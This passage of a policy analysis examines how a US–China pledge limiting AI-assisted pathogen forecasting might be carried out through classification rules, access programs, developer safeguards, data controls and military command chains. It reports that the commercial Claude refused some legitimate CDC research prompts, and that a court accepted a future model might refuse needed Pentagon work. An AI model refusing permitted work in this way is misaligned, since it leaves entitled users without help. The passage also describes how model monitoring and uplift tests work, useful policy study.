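- **What is secret?** It could be the model's parameters, the instructions a scientist gave it, the predictions, or the bare fact that a model can make them. If the parameters are secret, every scientist who runs the model needs a clearance. If only the predictions are secret, an uncleared person with a copy of the model can make them again.
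- **How specific must a result be?** A ranking of vaccines by how long they will last tells an attacker little. A list of the changes that defeat one of them tells him a lot more.
- **Can open data produce a secret?** The order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not. A model trained on published virus sequences may do exactly this. But a university or a foreign laboratory could train a similar model on the same data, and the order does not reach results that the government neither produced nor controls.
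- **Who decides, and when?** A contractor who thinks she has produced something secret must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. That works for one surprising experiment. A model can produce thousands of predictions overnight, so the guide would probably have to make whole kinds of output secret in advance, or have software sort them.
- **For how long?** The usual period is ten years, with a maximum of 25. An exception allows longer secrecy for "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction", and officials would have to say whether a virus that exists only in a file could be one.

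Waiting until results exist to decide whether to classify them risks leaving the government little control over publication, as US officials learned in 2011. Two teams with NIH funding, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Federal biosecurity advisers asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details, but the government couldn't require this because nobody had classified the work. In March 2012 the advisers read revised versions and supported publishing both, one by a divided vote, and the papers appeared within months.

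No public guidance from 2025 or 2026 answers these questions for AI-generated biological results. A classified guide may exist, since agencies do not publish all their guides. In 2024 Homeland Security officials recommended common federal guidance on what to classify in work that involves both AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Nothing public seems to have followed. In testimony to Congress, Pannu (2025) asked that the White House science office write a targeted framework for controlling biological data. The office's planned monitoring group on AI and biology could write it if the White House widened the group's assignment.

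Officials have gone further on computer security. In June 2026 Trump ordered several departments to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model needs closer attention (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). A similar process for biology would give a pledge a technical basis. It would also make the American definition of a dangerous model secret, which would be hard to explain to a partner that had promised not to use such a model.

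It is unclear who would write the guidance. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House biosecurity staff had shrunk rapidly after Trump returned to office, and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. Departments could write their own guides, but they would probably disagree about what was secret. The vaccine forecast involves two departments, and one might classify it while the other did not.

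### Special access programs

A special access program is a classified program that limits who may know about it more strictly than its classification level requires. Even someone with a top secret clearance cannot see a program's details unless its managers add them to the access list. The existence of the most sensitive programs is also secret.

The order on classification normally lets only six officials, or their principal deputies, create such a program. They head the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies as a group, and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and State. Every department with a laboratory that a pledge would have to cover could therefore hide work this way. The department's head must find that the information faces an exceptional threat and that normal rules will not protect it, and must review the program every year. The office that oversees classification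 across the government gets access, but a department can limit it to the office's director and one colleague, or in extreme cases to the director alone. The national security adviser can ask for a briefing on any of the programs.

Congress gets a yearly report on the Pentagon's secret programs, and the Pentagon must normally notify the defense committees 30 days before it starts a new one. If the defense secretary decides that reporting a program this way would be too risky, he can leave it out and tell only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. They would have to judge whether a forecast was consistent with a pledge, usually without being able to ask a biologist. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which handles treaties, is not one of the defense committees.

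If the sponsor moved the vaccine forecast into a special access program, the yearly list of biological projects sent to the Pentagon's treaty manager might no longer mention it. If nobody in the review group had access, its members could truthfully report that every project they knew of complied with the pledge, and an American diplomat could repeat this to his Chinese counterpart in good faith. The scientists might not know that nobody had reviewed the project either, because they could assume that someone with the right clearance had done so.

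There can be good reasons to restrict access to a biological program. If an enemy learned which change to a pathogen defeats the vaccine soldiers receive, those soldiers would be in more danger, and each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. But adding one treaty lawyer carries little risk. The president could require that a named lawyer from outside the sponsoring office have access to every biological program, and that no department create a new program without that lawyer's written opinion. The order would allow this, because it requires only that the number of people with access be "reasonably small".

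### The toxin that the CIA kept

The best-known American failure to carry out Nixon's renunciation happened in a program that very few people knew about. From 1952, the CIA paid the Special Operations Division, a small Army unit at Fort Detrick, to develop and store poisons and germs for the agency's use. The managers of the project, code-named MKNAOMI, wrote down as little as they could.

When Nixon extended his renunciation to toxins in February 1970, the Army unit had to dispose of its stock. Richard Helms, then the CIA director, later testified that he had told his subordinates to get rid of the agency's material. He gave the order orally, and Senate investigators found no written version. Nathan Gordon, a CIA chemist whose branch was responsible for the agency's stock, had drafted a memorandum proposing to move it to a private laboratory, but nobody signed it. Gordon then had the toxin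 brought to a CIA building in Washington. The store contained about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. These amounts were tiny compared with the Army's stocks, but the shellfish toxin was enough, in principle, to kill thousands of people.

The toxin stayed there for five years. CIA employees found it in 1975 while the agency was reviewing its past, and William Colby, then the director, told Frank Church's Senate committee, which was investigating the intelligence agencies. The committee made the toxin the subject of its first public hearings that September. Gordon testified that he never received an order to destroy it. He had thought Nixon's directive was meant for the Defense Department, and he considered the toxin a chemical. It was also rare and had taken a lot of work to extract, which gave a scientist an obvious reason to keep it.

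His reading was wrong, but the written orders made the mistake easier. Kissinger's first order had given the CIA's director the job of watching other countries' programs, and his order on toxins referred to military programs. Neither told the CIA to count its own stocks and report that they had been destroyed. The officials who supervised the destruction worked from Army records, which were unlikely to lead them to a storeroom at another agency.

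An AI forecast would be even easier to keep. It needs no physical storage, and a scientist who had spent a year on it could leave a copy on a classified drive without thinking of it as disobedience. A directive implementing a research limit would therefore have to name the intelligence agencies as well as the three departments, and require each to search its files and sign a statement of what it found, even if it found nothing. Helms might have asked more questions if he had been required to sign an inventory.

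### The Soviet program behind a civilian cover

The Soviet Union violated the BWC in a different way. It helped draft the treaty, signed it in April 1972, and served with the United States and Britain as one of the three governments that keep its official records. At about the same time, Soviet leaders under Leonid Brezhnev approved a large expansion of their biological weapons program.

The Soviet leadership added Biopreparat to the Defense Ministry's existing biological laboratories. Biopreparat looked like a civilian medicine and biotechnology enterprise and did some real work in those fields, but military officers held many of its senior posts, and the Defense Ministry ordered its weapons research. Institutes under the health and agriculture ministries also contributed. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, later known as Ken Alibek, estimated that the whole program had about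 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. Other estimates are lower, but by all of them the program was many times the size of the one Nixon closed.

The secrecy affected insiders as well as foreigners. Alibek recalled that when he was recruited, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told him about the treaty and said the Americans were surely breaking it too. He had no way to check. American secrecy did not cause the Soviet program, but it made it easier to reassure recruits with this claim.

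Outsiders had a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible for years. One was Matthew Meselson, who had argued for Nixon's renunciation and later led the research that traced the deaths to the plant. The program became clear to outsiders only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it. Alibek defected in 1992, twenty years after the treaty opened for signature, and that year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program had continued and ordered it to end.

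A signed inventory, a treaty lawyer with access to every program and a clear classification guide help a leader who wants his order obeyed. Nixon had no known wish to keep the 11 grams of shellfish toxin retained despite his order, and a one-page questionnaire might have uncovered the toxin. These measures would not have stopped the Soviet program, because Brezhnev would have used them to hide it better.

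A foreign government would find it hard to tell whether a project that should have stopped had continued by mistake or on purpose. If Chinese intelligence learned of an AI forecast that the Pentagon had forgotten to stop, analysts in Beijing would probably not assume an administrative error. American analysts would be just as suspicious of a stray project in China, where secrecy law makes an innocent explanation even harder to document. A government that discovers such a project in its own files therefore has good reason to tell the other side before anyone else does, but its officials would have an equally strong reason to classify it.

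## Limits on access to AI models and biological data

Even a program that only a handful of people know about needs an AI model and biological data. Private companies own most of the strongest models, and universities, hospitals and the operators of public databases hold much of the data. Any of these organizations could refuse a request from the vaccine-forecast team, even if no government reviewer knew about the project.

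American defense laboratories can get permission to use AI models in most of the ways that ordinary customers cannot. Companies have built versions of their models for national security work, and the Pentagon insists on contracts that let it use a model for any lawful purpose. A pledge would not change those contracts.

### Who can refuse a request

| Limit | Who decides | Whether it binds a defense laboratory |
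|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer | Yes, but often in a looser government version |
| Safeguards that block biological requests | The developer, or whoever runs the model | Yes on the commercial version; on a government version it depends on the agreement |
| Vetted access for trusted scientists | The developer | The laboratory can apply for an exemption |
| Government version of a model | The developer and the agency | Developers make it for customers like this one |
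| Contract terms | The company and the agency's contracting officers | Yes, but the Pentagon demands "any lawful use" |
| Logs of prompts and answers | Whoever runs the model | Yes, though the developer may never see them |
| Control of training data | Database owners, research funders and developers | Yes for other people's data, no for its own |

The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI forbid ordinary customers to use their AI models for biological weapons. Both also run classifiers, smaller programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous biology and can block them. Anthropic introduced a stricter set with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI also said that year that it would offer a less restricted model to vetted customers in biodefense and the life sciences. A defense laboratory would probably be a strong candidate,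 but OpenAI would decide whether to give it access.

Government scientists have already run into these blocks. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

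The Pentagon has used a different version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The court found that the usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. In its legal complaint, quoted in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026), Anthropic describes Claude Gov as less likely to refuse work such as threat analysis. There seems to be no public account of how Claude Gov handles questions about pathogens.

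OpenAI kept more control in its agreement with the Pentagon for classified work, reached at the end of February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards, can update the classifiers, does not supply a version with the "guardrails off", and keeps cleared employees involved. This arrangement would make a pledge easier to enforce, because OpenAI could in principle block a forbidden kind of forecast. But biological research is not among the three uses that OpenAI (2026) rules out for the Pentagon, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

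### How defense laboratories obtain the models

In June 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it made similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to the department's 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. An Army scientist can therefore ask a chatbot about a virus without buying anything, although these general-purpose tools may not suit classified or specialized work.

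The Energy Department's laboratories arranged their own access to AI models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists there and at Livermore and Sandia. Livermore expanded access to Claude to about 10,000 staff that July. In November 2025 Trump ordered the department to build the Genesis Mission, a shared platform of supercomputers, AI models and federal scientific data. The department announced agreements with 24 organizations the following month, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Genesis Mission would be a natural place to run the vaccine forecast because it is meant to bring data and computing together.

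The laboratories also test models for the companies. In 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of whether a model could help people carry out biology lab tasks. Testers have to ask a model for dangerous help to find out whether it will provide any, so a research limit without an exception for testing would stop the work officials use to identify dangerous models.

The White House can quickly change which AI models laboratories use, as it showed in early 2026. On February 27, Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Within days, the part of the Energy Department that oversees Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia told its teams to pause work that used Claude, and Homeland Security officials gave instructions to block Anthropic's tools on their network. Including the Pentagon, the change affected all three departments that matter most for a pledge. By comparison, Nixon's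 officials took more than a year to start destroying germs after he renounced biological weapons.

An order about a research topic would be slower to apply than one about a named product. IT staff can find every copy of a product from purchase records and network traffic, but those records don't show which scientists have asked a model how a virus might change.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

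Trump's order came out of a contract dispute. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The department had been asking Anthropic for such terms since the previous fall. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth answered that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never claim a veto over it.

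Neither restriction concerned biology. Anthropic has also let the military use Claude for weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). A clause allowing any lawful use still rules out biological weapons, because developing one is a federal crime.

On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let him exclude its products from certain defense work. Anthropic challenged both designations and has won one case and lost the other.

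- In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the judge found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model.
- On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority saw "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that the second law does not require a bad motive, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the judges accepted that it might train a future version to refuse work the Pentagon needs.

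Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court does not appear to have decided as of early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

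The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government, unlike a company, answers for its military decisions, and that a model that refused an order during an operation could get people killed. But 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

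The evidence in the case should worry any developer that wants to block biological requests from the government. The appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The agency was apparently the CDC, and Anthropic had already fixed the problem there. Steptoe also notes the court's view that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for refusing its contract terms.

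#### What the clause means for a pledge

If Trump and Xi agreed to a research limit and did nothing else, the vaccine forecast would still be lawful, so a contract that allows any lawful use would cover it. If the developer objected that the president had promised to limit such research, the Pentagon could answer that the promise was not a law.

A developer could try to write the pledge into its own terms. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". A clause enforcing a non-binding pledge would also constrain the department beyond the law, so few companies would be likely to insist on one unless the White House asked them to.

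Congress could settle the matter by making it unlawful to produce the forbidden forecasts without approval. The lawful-use clause would then exclude unapproved forecasts, and no contract would need to change. A binding Pentagon directive would also stop the department's own staff from producing them, but it would not necessarily give the developer a right to refuse. OpenAI's contract allows lawful uses that are consistent with "operational requirements", among other conditions. A directive might count as one of those requirements, which would give OpenAI grounds to object if the department breached it.

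A directive would also be less secure than a statute. Hegseth's AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, GovCIO Media reports. The board might therefore be able to waive an approval step for biological forecasts. It presumably could not waive an order signed by the president, so the White House could better protect the limit by putting it in such an order and stating that only the president may lift it.

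Because of the dispute, some government contractors may now have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products in federal work, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This could help officials carry out a pledge, since they would need a similar inventory of every model that a biodefense contractor uses.

### How much the models help

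The case for limiting access depends on how much the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Most public evidence comes from tests of ordinary people using the models or of the models alone, and developers have since replaced the models used in the main trials with stronger ones.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, and its partners published a test in 2025 with 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists got 22 percent right on questions chosen to match their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model got 44 percent. The test shows that a model can give expert-level advice. But a virologist in a state program can repeat an experiment or ask a colleague, so the score she gets working alone on a written test is a poor measure of what her team can do.

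Anthropic tried to measure how much Claude Opus 4 helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and reported the results in its system card, the report on safety tests released with the model in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent. Each group had only eight to ten people, and nobody tried to carry out a plan. A state program would have specialists to write its plans and would not need to hide its acquisition of materials from its own government.

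Work done entirely on a computer is closer to the vaccine forecast. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and other organizations gave novices difficult biology problems, some of which took many hours. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the available expert scores on three of four tests. A defense laboratory might therefore be able to assign some analysis to less specialized staff. Unlike a forecast of how a virus will change, though, these problems had known answers.

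The results were much weaker when people had to do hands-on laboratory work. In an eight-week randomized trial in the summer of 2025, Active Site, another non-profit, had 153 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. In the group with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. It provides almost no evidence about a state program, whose staff already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

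Experts probably gain speed and a wider range of ideas from AI. In December 2025 OpenAI and the company Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes to a standard, harmless cloning procedure that made it 79 times as efficient. The results could be tested quickly, which allowed the model to improve its suggestions over several rounds. Defense scientists could not count on such quick tests for most problems. No public trial has compared an experienced state biodefense team with and without AI, so officials deciding whether to limit such a team's access would have to guess how much defense they were giving up and how much danger they were avoiding.

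### Models built for biology

The vaccine forecast may not need a chatbot for its main calculation. Biologists also use specialized models that learn from DNA, proteins or viral sequences and return predictions. In 2023, researchers at Harvard and Oxford published a model in *Nature* that forecasts which changes might help a virus escape antibodies. They built it to help vaccine designers, and using it did not require a chatbot company's permission.

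Specialized models can also design DNA. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford used a DNA model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. This was an advance in what a model can produce, but the team started from a small, well-studied virus and needed laboratory tests to find the designs that worked. The result does not show that anyone could do the same for a virus that infects people.

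In early 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that only about 3 percent of the more than 350 biological AI models it had catalogued had safeguards. Conversation filters are little use for models that take biological sequences as input. Some developers have instead left dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants when it trained its Evo 2 model, which it then released openly.

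Leaving biological data out of AI models probably limits amateurs more than defense laboratories. An Army institute that studies dangerous pathogens has its own measurements, staff who understand them, and access to military supercomputers. It could train its own model for a protective purpose without asking any company. A pledge could affect this kind of work only through the laboratory's managers or whoever controls the data.

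A general-purpose chatbot can still help a small team do more by writing the code for an analysis, choosing a specialized model and summarizing the results. If the chatbot's developer blocked such requests, the team would work more slowly but could keep using its specialized model.

### Models that anyone can download

Access limits are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A laboratory that runs one on its own computers needs no account with the developer. The developer cannot see the laboratory's prompts, update the safeguards on its copy or cut off its access. The usage policy applies only as a license term, which the developer would struggle to enforce against a secret program.

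The effect of restricting access to closed models depends on how far open models trail them. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the gap in general capability was about three months on average. That figure varies with the measure, has probably changed since, and is not specific to biology. But if the gap is between a few months and a year, refusing a state program access to a closed model would delay it very little compared with the years such programs last. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which both American and Chinese military laboratories could use.

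Limits on closed models can still help, even if they delay access by only a few months. When a new model first shows a dangerous ability, officials could use that time to improve DNA screening or vaccines. The limits also hinder people with few skills, who may not be able to run a large model themselves. A defense laboratory, however, has the computers and experts to do so, so only an order from its own government would reliably stop it.

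Such an order could also cover open-weight models. The White House could forbid any unapproved forecast, whichever model produced it, and require laboratories to record every run on their own machines. The limit would then depend entirely on government officials, because no outside company would have records to check theirs against.

### Control of pathogen data

Data may be easier to control than models in some cases, because the most useful measurements are expensive and few laboratories can make them. A model learns much more about how dangerous a virus is from experiments that link changes in the genome to changes in what the virus does than from the genome sequence alone.

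Scientists already accept some limits. Users of GISAID, the main database for influenza sequences, must identify themselves and agree to its terms. In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in China and several other countries from its controlled-access repositories, which mostly hold human genetic data. The American government can therefore quickly restrict biological data by country.

In 2025, Jassi Pannu asked Congress for a targeted framework on biological data. In February 2026, Pannu and other researchers proposed five "biosecurity data levels" in *Science*, loosely modeled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would remain completely open. The higher levels would cover new data that could teach a model how viruses infect people or become more dangerous. To use that data, scientists would have to prove their identity and a legitimate purpose, or work inside a secure computing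 system.

The scheme is attractive because it would not restrict the great majority of biologists. Critics of data controls reply that outbreaks move quickly and that scientists in poorer countries could lose access when they most need it. Nobody can withdraw data that are already public, so the controls would mainly affect data from future experiments. Someone would also have to decide which experiments were dangerous before knowing what a model could learn from them.

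Under such a system, a defense laboratory would probably both request sequences from civilian databases and produce some of the most sensitive measurements itself. If the rules applied only to data that scientists publish or deposit, the laboratory could keep its own data in-house and use them as it liked. For a research limit to work, the White House would also have to require approval for training a model on restricted data inside government.

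### What the vaccine-forecast team would have to request

The Livermore scientists on the vaccine-forecast project might want a general model to write code, a specialized model to make the forecast, and the Army laboratory's measurements of how well current vaccines work. Today they might use a government version of the general model, run the specialized one on their own supercomputer, and get the Army's data through the project's Pentagon sponsor. Each approver would check something different, such as computer security, cost or the classification of the data. Possibly none would check whether the forecast was consistent with a promise to China.

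A research limit could combine these decisions in one request. The team would name the vaccine, models and data, explain who would receive the results, and attach the treaty reviewers' approval. The supercomputer's managers could refuse to start the job without an approval number. If the reviewers had allowed only a ranking of which vaccines hold up best, the computer could give the team the ranking and keep the detailed predictions in a restricted file.

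The laboratory could also log each user's name, the model and its version, the time, the data files, the prompts and the results. An internal auditor, perhaps from the department's inspector general, could compare the log with the approval. The auditor might find runs from before the approval date, a dataset for a different pathogen, or someone outside the project opening the restricted file. A change in what users ask the model would be a stronger warning. If a team with permission to rank vaccines kept asking how to make the virus more harmful, the auditor would have good reason to interview its members.

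Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, so an auditor probably would not have to read thousands of prompts. She could start with those that scored highest and a random sample of the rest. But legitimate vaccine research would also score high because it concerns dangerous pathogens, and a hostile project could consist of ordinary questions. The log would show what the scientists did, but she would have to judge their purpose from their plans, funding and use of the results.

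The auditor would also see only the computers she knew about. If scientists ran an open-weight model on a separate network, there would be a log only if the laboratory had set one up. She could check equipment lists and computing budgets for machines without logs. But if the project belonged to a special access program, she couldn't do any of this until the program's managers put her on the access list.

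## How a pledge could reach the PLA and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences

If the Chinese military wanted its own forecast of how a virus might escape existing vaccines, it would probably ask the Academy of Military Medical Sciences (AMMS), the main biodefense institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). An order to stop or restrict the forecast would have to come through the Communist Party and the military, which the Party controls. Much less is public about that process than about the American one, so outsiders have to infer parts of it from how the PLA has handled other orders.

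### What AMMS does

The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, founded the Academy of Military Medical Sciences (AMMS) in Shanghai in August 1951 to solve medical problems facing Chinese troops in Korea. The academy moved to Beijing in 1958. Its Chinese-language sixtieth-anniversary history (2011) lists biodefense among its main fields, alongside medical protection against nuclear and chemical weapons. Its staff identify and trace dangerous pathogens, develop vaccines and drugs, and build protective equipment. They also do a great deal of ordinary medicine. By 2011, AMMS held certificates for 128 new drugs, and its scientists had developed a malaria treatment that the World Health Organization recommends.

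AMMS has worked with civilians for decades. Its scientists led more than 50 other Chinese institutions in a project to catalogue the proteins of the human liver, which suggests they were familiar with large biological datasets long before current AI models. In 2020 an AMMS team developed a COVID-19 vaccine with the company CanSino Biologics. The CMC approved it for military use that June, eight months before civilian regulators approved it for the public.

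In 2017 Xi Jinping reorganized military research and put AMMS under the Academy of Military Sciences, which had mostly written doctrine until then. Joel Wuthnow, a PLA specialist at the US National Defense University, describes the change in the Jamestown Foundation's *China's “New” Academy of Military Science*. Six institutes joined the parent academy, including AMMS and an institute for chemical defense. The parent academy reports directly to the CMC and, according to its own 2021 profile, is a think tank for the CMC and the Party leadership, so it advises the people who would regulate it.

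A pledge would have to reach PLA bodies besides AMMS. The Jamestown Foundation's list of PLA schools includes an Army Medical University and an Army institute for nuclear, biological and chemical defense, neither of which belongs to AMMS. The American research institute FDD (2026) reports that the head of a PLA academy for radiological, chemical and biological defense was among the generals at a training program for Russian soldiers. Some military laboratories are on civilian campuses. Fudan University, for example, lists a PLA key laboratory for drug delivery among its research platforms. An order addressed only to AMMS would not cover any of these, just as an order to the Pentagon would not cover the Energy Department.

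#### What the United States says about it

In December 2021 the US Commerce Department put AMMS and eleven of its institutes on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. The Federal Register's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) states that they used biotechnology to support military users, "to include purported brain-control weaponry". Commerce did not accuse them in the notice of making biological weapons. It also did not elaborate on the brain-control claim, according to Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities*, and the word "purported" leaves it unclear whether American officials thought such weapons existed. *China Reform Monitor No. 1488* (Eisenman, 2021) reports that US officials also accused China of using biotechnology for gene editing and to enhance human performance.

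The brain-control claim may come partly from Chinese writing. In 2015 He Fuchu, then president of AMMS, argued that biotechnology would become a new commanding height of national defense, with examples ranging from new materials to weapons that affect the brain. An essay like this shows what interested a senior officer, but not that anyone built a weapon.

The State Department's separate charge about toxins concerns "military medical institutions", a phrase from its 2022 report quoted in The Washington Times (2022). The phrase fits AMMS, but it would also fit other PLA bodies.

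Outsiders can document AMMS's vaccines, drugs and public biodefense work. American officials allege that AMMS also does military research on toxins and the brain, but there is little public evidence for this. Nobody outside China seems to know how much threat assessment AMMS does, how often it uses AI for this, or whether any of the work would violate the BWC.

The export listing would complicate a pledge. American exports to AMMS that the rules cover need a license, which the government refuses by default. Akin Gump's *Prominent Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences is Added to Export Control* (2021) warned that American universities working with AMMS scientists also have to check whether they might transfer restricted items. Chinese negotiators might ask for AMMS to come off the list in return for a research limit. A committee of several US departments can add an organization by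 majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so the Pentagon or the Energy Department could block the removal alone.

### From Xi Jinping to a project leader

Xi leads the Communist Party and chairs the CMC. Under what the Party calls the chairman responsibility system, the final decision on any military question is his. Suppose he agreed to the research limit on AI forecasts. The order would probably pass through these hands:

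| Who | What they would have to do | How the order could fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, as CMC chairman | Tell the military that the statement applies to it | He treats the statement as diplomacy and gives no instruction |
| CMC departments | Write the rule and define "predict" and "more harmful" | Departments disagree, or each leaves the work to another |
| Academy of Military Sciences | Send the rule to all its institutes and change their research plans | It sends the rule to AMMS but not to the chemical defense institute |
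| AMMS's Party committee | Decide which projects the rule covers | It finds that every project is protective |
| Project leader | Stop the forecast or ask for permission | He describes the forecast as something else |

At least two CMC departments could reasonably claim the job of writing the rule. The Science and Technology Commission guides advanced military research, and the Logistic Support Department runs military medicine. The CMC's office for international military cooperation would also want a say because the pledge would be a promise to a foreign government.

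A Party committee leads each sizeable PLA unit, and its members are supposed to decide important matters together. The unit's commander shares authority with a political commissar, an officer responsible for loyalty and discipline. At AMMS the committee would probably decide how to apply the order. Its scientific members would understand the vaccine forecast, but its political members would worry about how their superiors would see it. If the CMC's rule was vague, the committee might well ask for clarification rather than risk a mistake, and the scientists could lose months waiting.

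It is unclear whether Xi's earlier promises on military AI have become orders to the PLA. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Peking University scholar Qi Haotian compares the two countries. As evidence of American restraint, he cites a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. For China, he cites a governance initiative, position papers and statements at the United Nations, but no internal PLA rule. The PLA may well have secret rules that he could not cite or does not know about. His comparison still gives an American negotiator no public example of a Chinese leader's statement on AI becoming a military order.

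### Why the Foreign Ministry cannot give the order

China's Foreign Ministry would negotiate most of the pledge's text. It handles the country's public position on biological weapons. In November 2025, it publicized a government white paper on arms control and a workshop in Guangzhou on carrying out the BWC in Southeast Asia. But the ministry belongs to the State Council, China's civilian cabinet, which does not command the PLA. Even the defense ministry mainly handles the PLA's relations with outsiders rather than commanding it.

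China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs can ask the military to cooperate. The ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) describes the defense ministry as one of several departments that work together on the treaty. Fujian Li and Yizhe Li of China Foreign Affairs University write in UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025) that several civilian ministries and the armed forces jointly lead a broader mechanism covering all biosecurity. The Party's National Security Commission sets up this mechanism under the Biosecurity Law, according to Covington's *China Enacts Biosecurity Law* (2020). Xi also chairs that commission, so he could use it to give civilian and military officials the same definition of a forbidden forecast, and then enforce the definition in the PLA through the CMC.

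China's Foreign Ministry may have to explain military programs it does not control, as happened in 2007. On January 11 the PLA destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a missile, while Chinese diplomats were campaigning for a treaty against weapons in space. The ministry did not publicly confirm the test until January 23. American officials wondered whether the PLA had told the diplomats beforehand, though the ministry may simply have been waiting for permission to speak.

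AMMS could narrow that distance because some of its experts do arms control work. Its 2011 history mentions biological arms control and says that AMMS nominated experts for the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. Such experts could tell Chinese negotiators which wording a laboratory could follow. They would also be more likely to accept a pledge they had helped write, as Chayes argued about American agencies. But they would have a strong reason to include an exception for their own research.

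Some Chinese scholars are wary of letting the talks go very far into military matters. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University advises both governments to build on principles they already share, "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes that China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US" (aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). American negotiators would probably fail if they asked the PLA to copy the Pentagon's review system. They might do better to agree on a result, such as senior approval for certain forecasts, and let the CMC decide how to achieve it.

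### What the removal of senior officers changes

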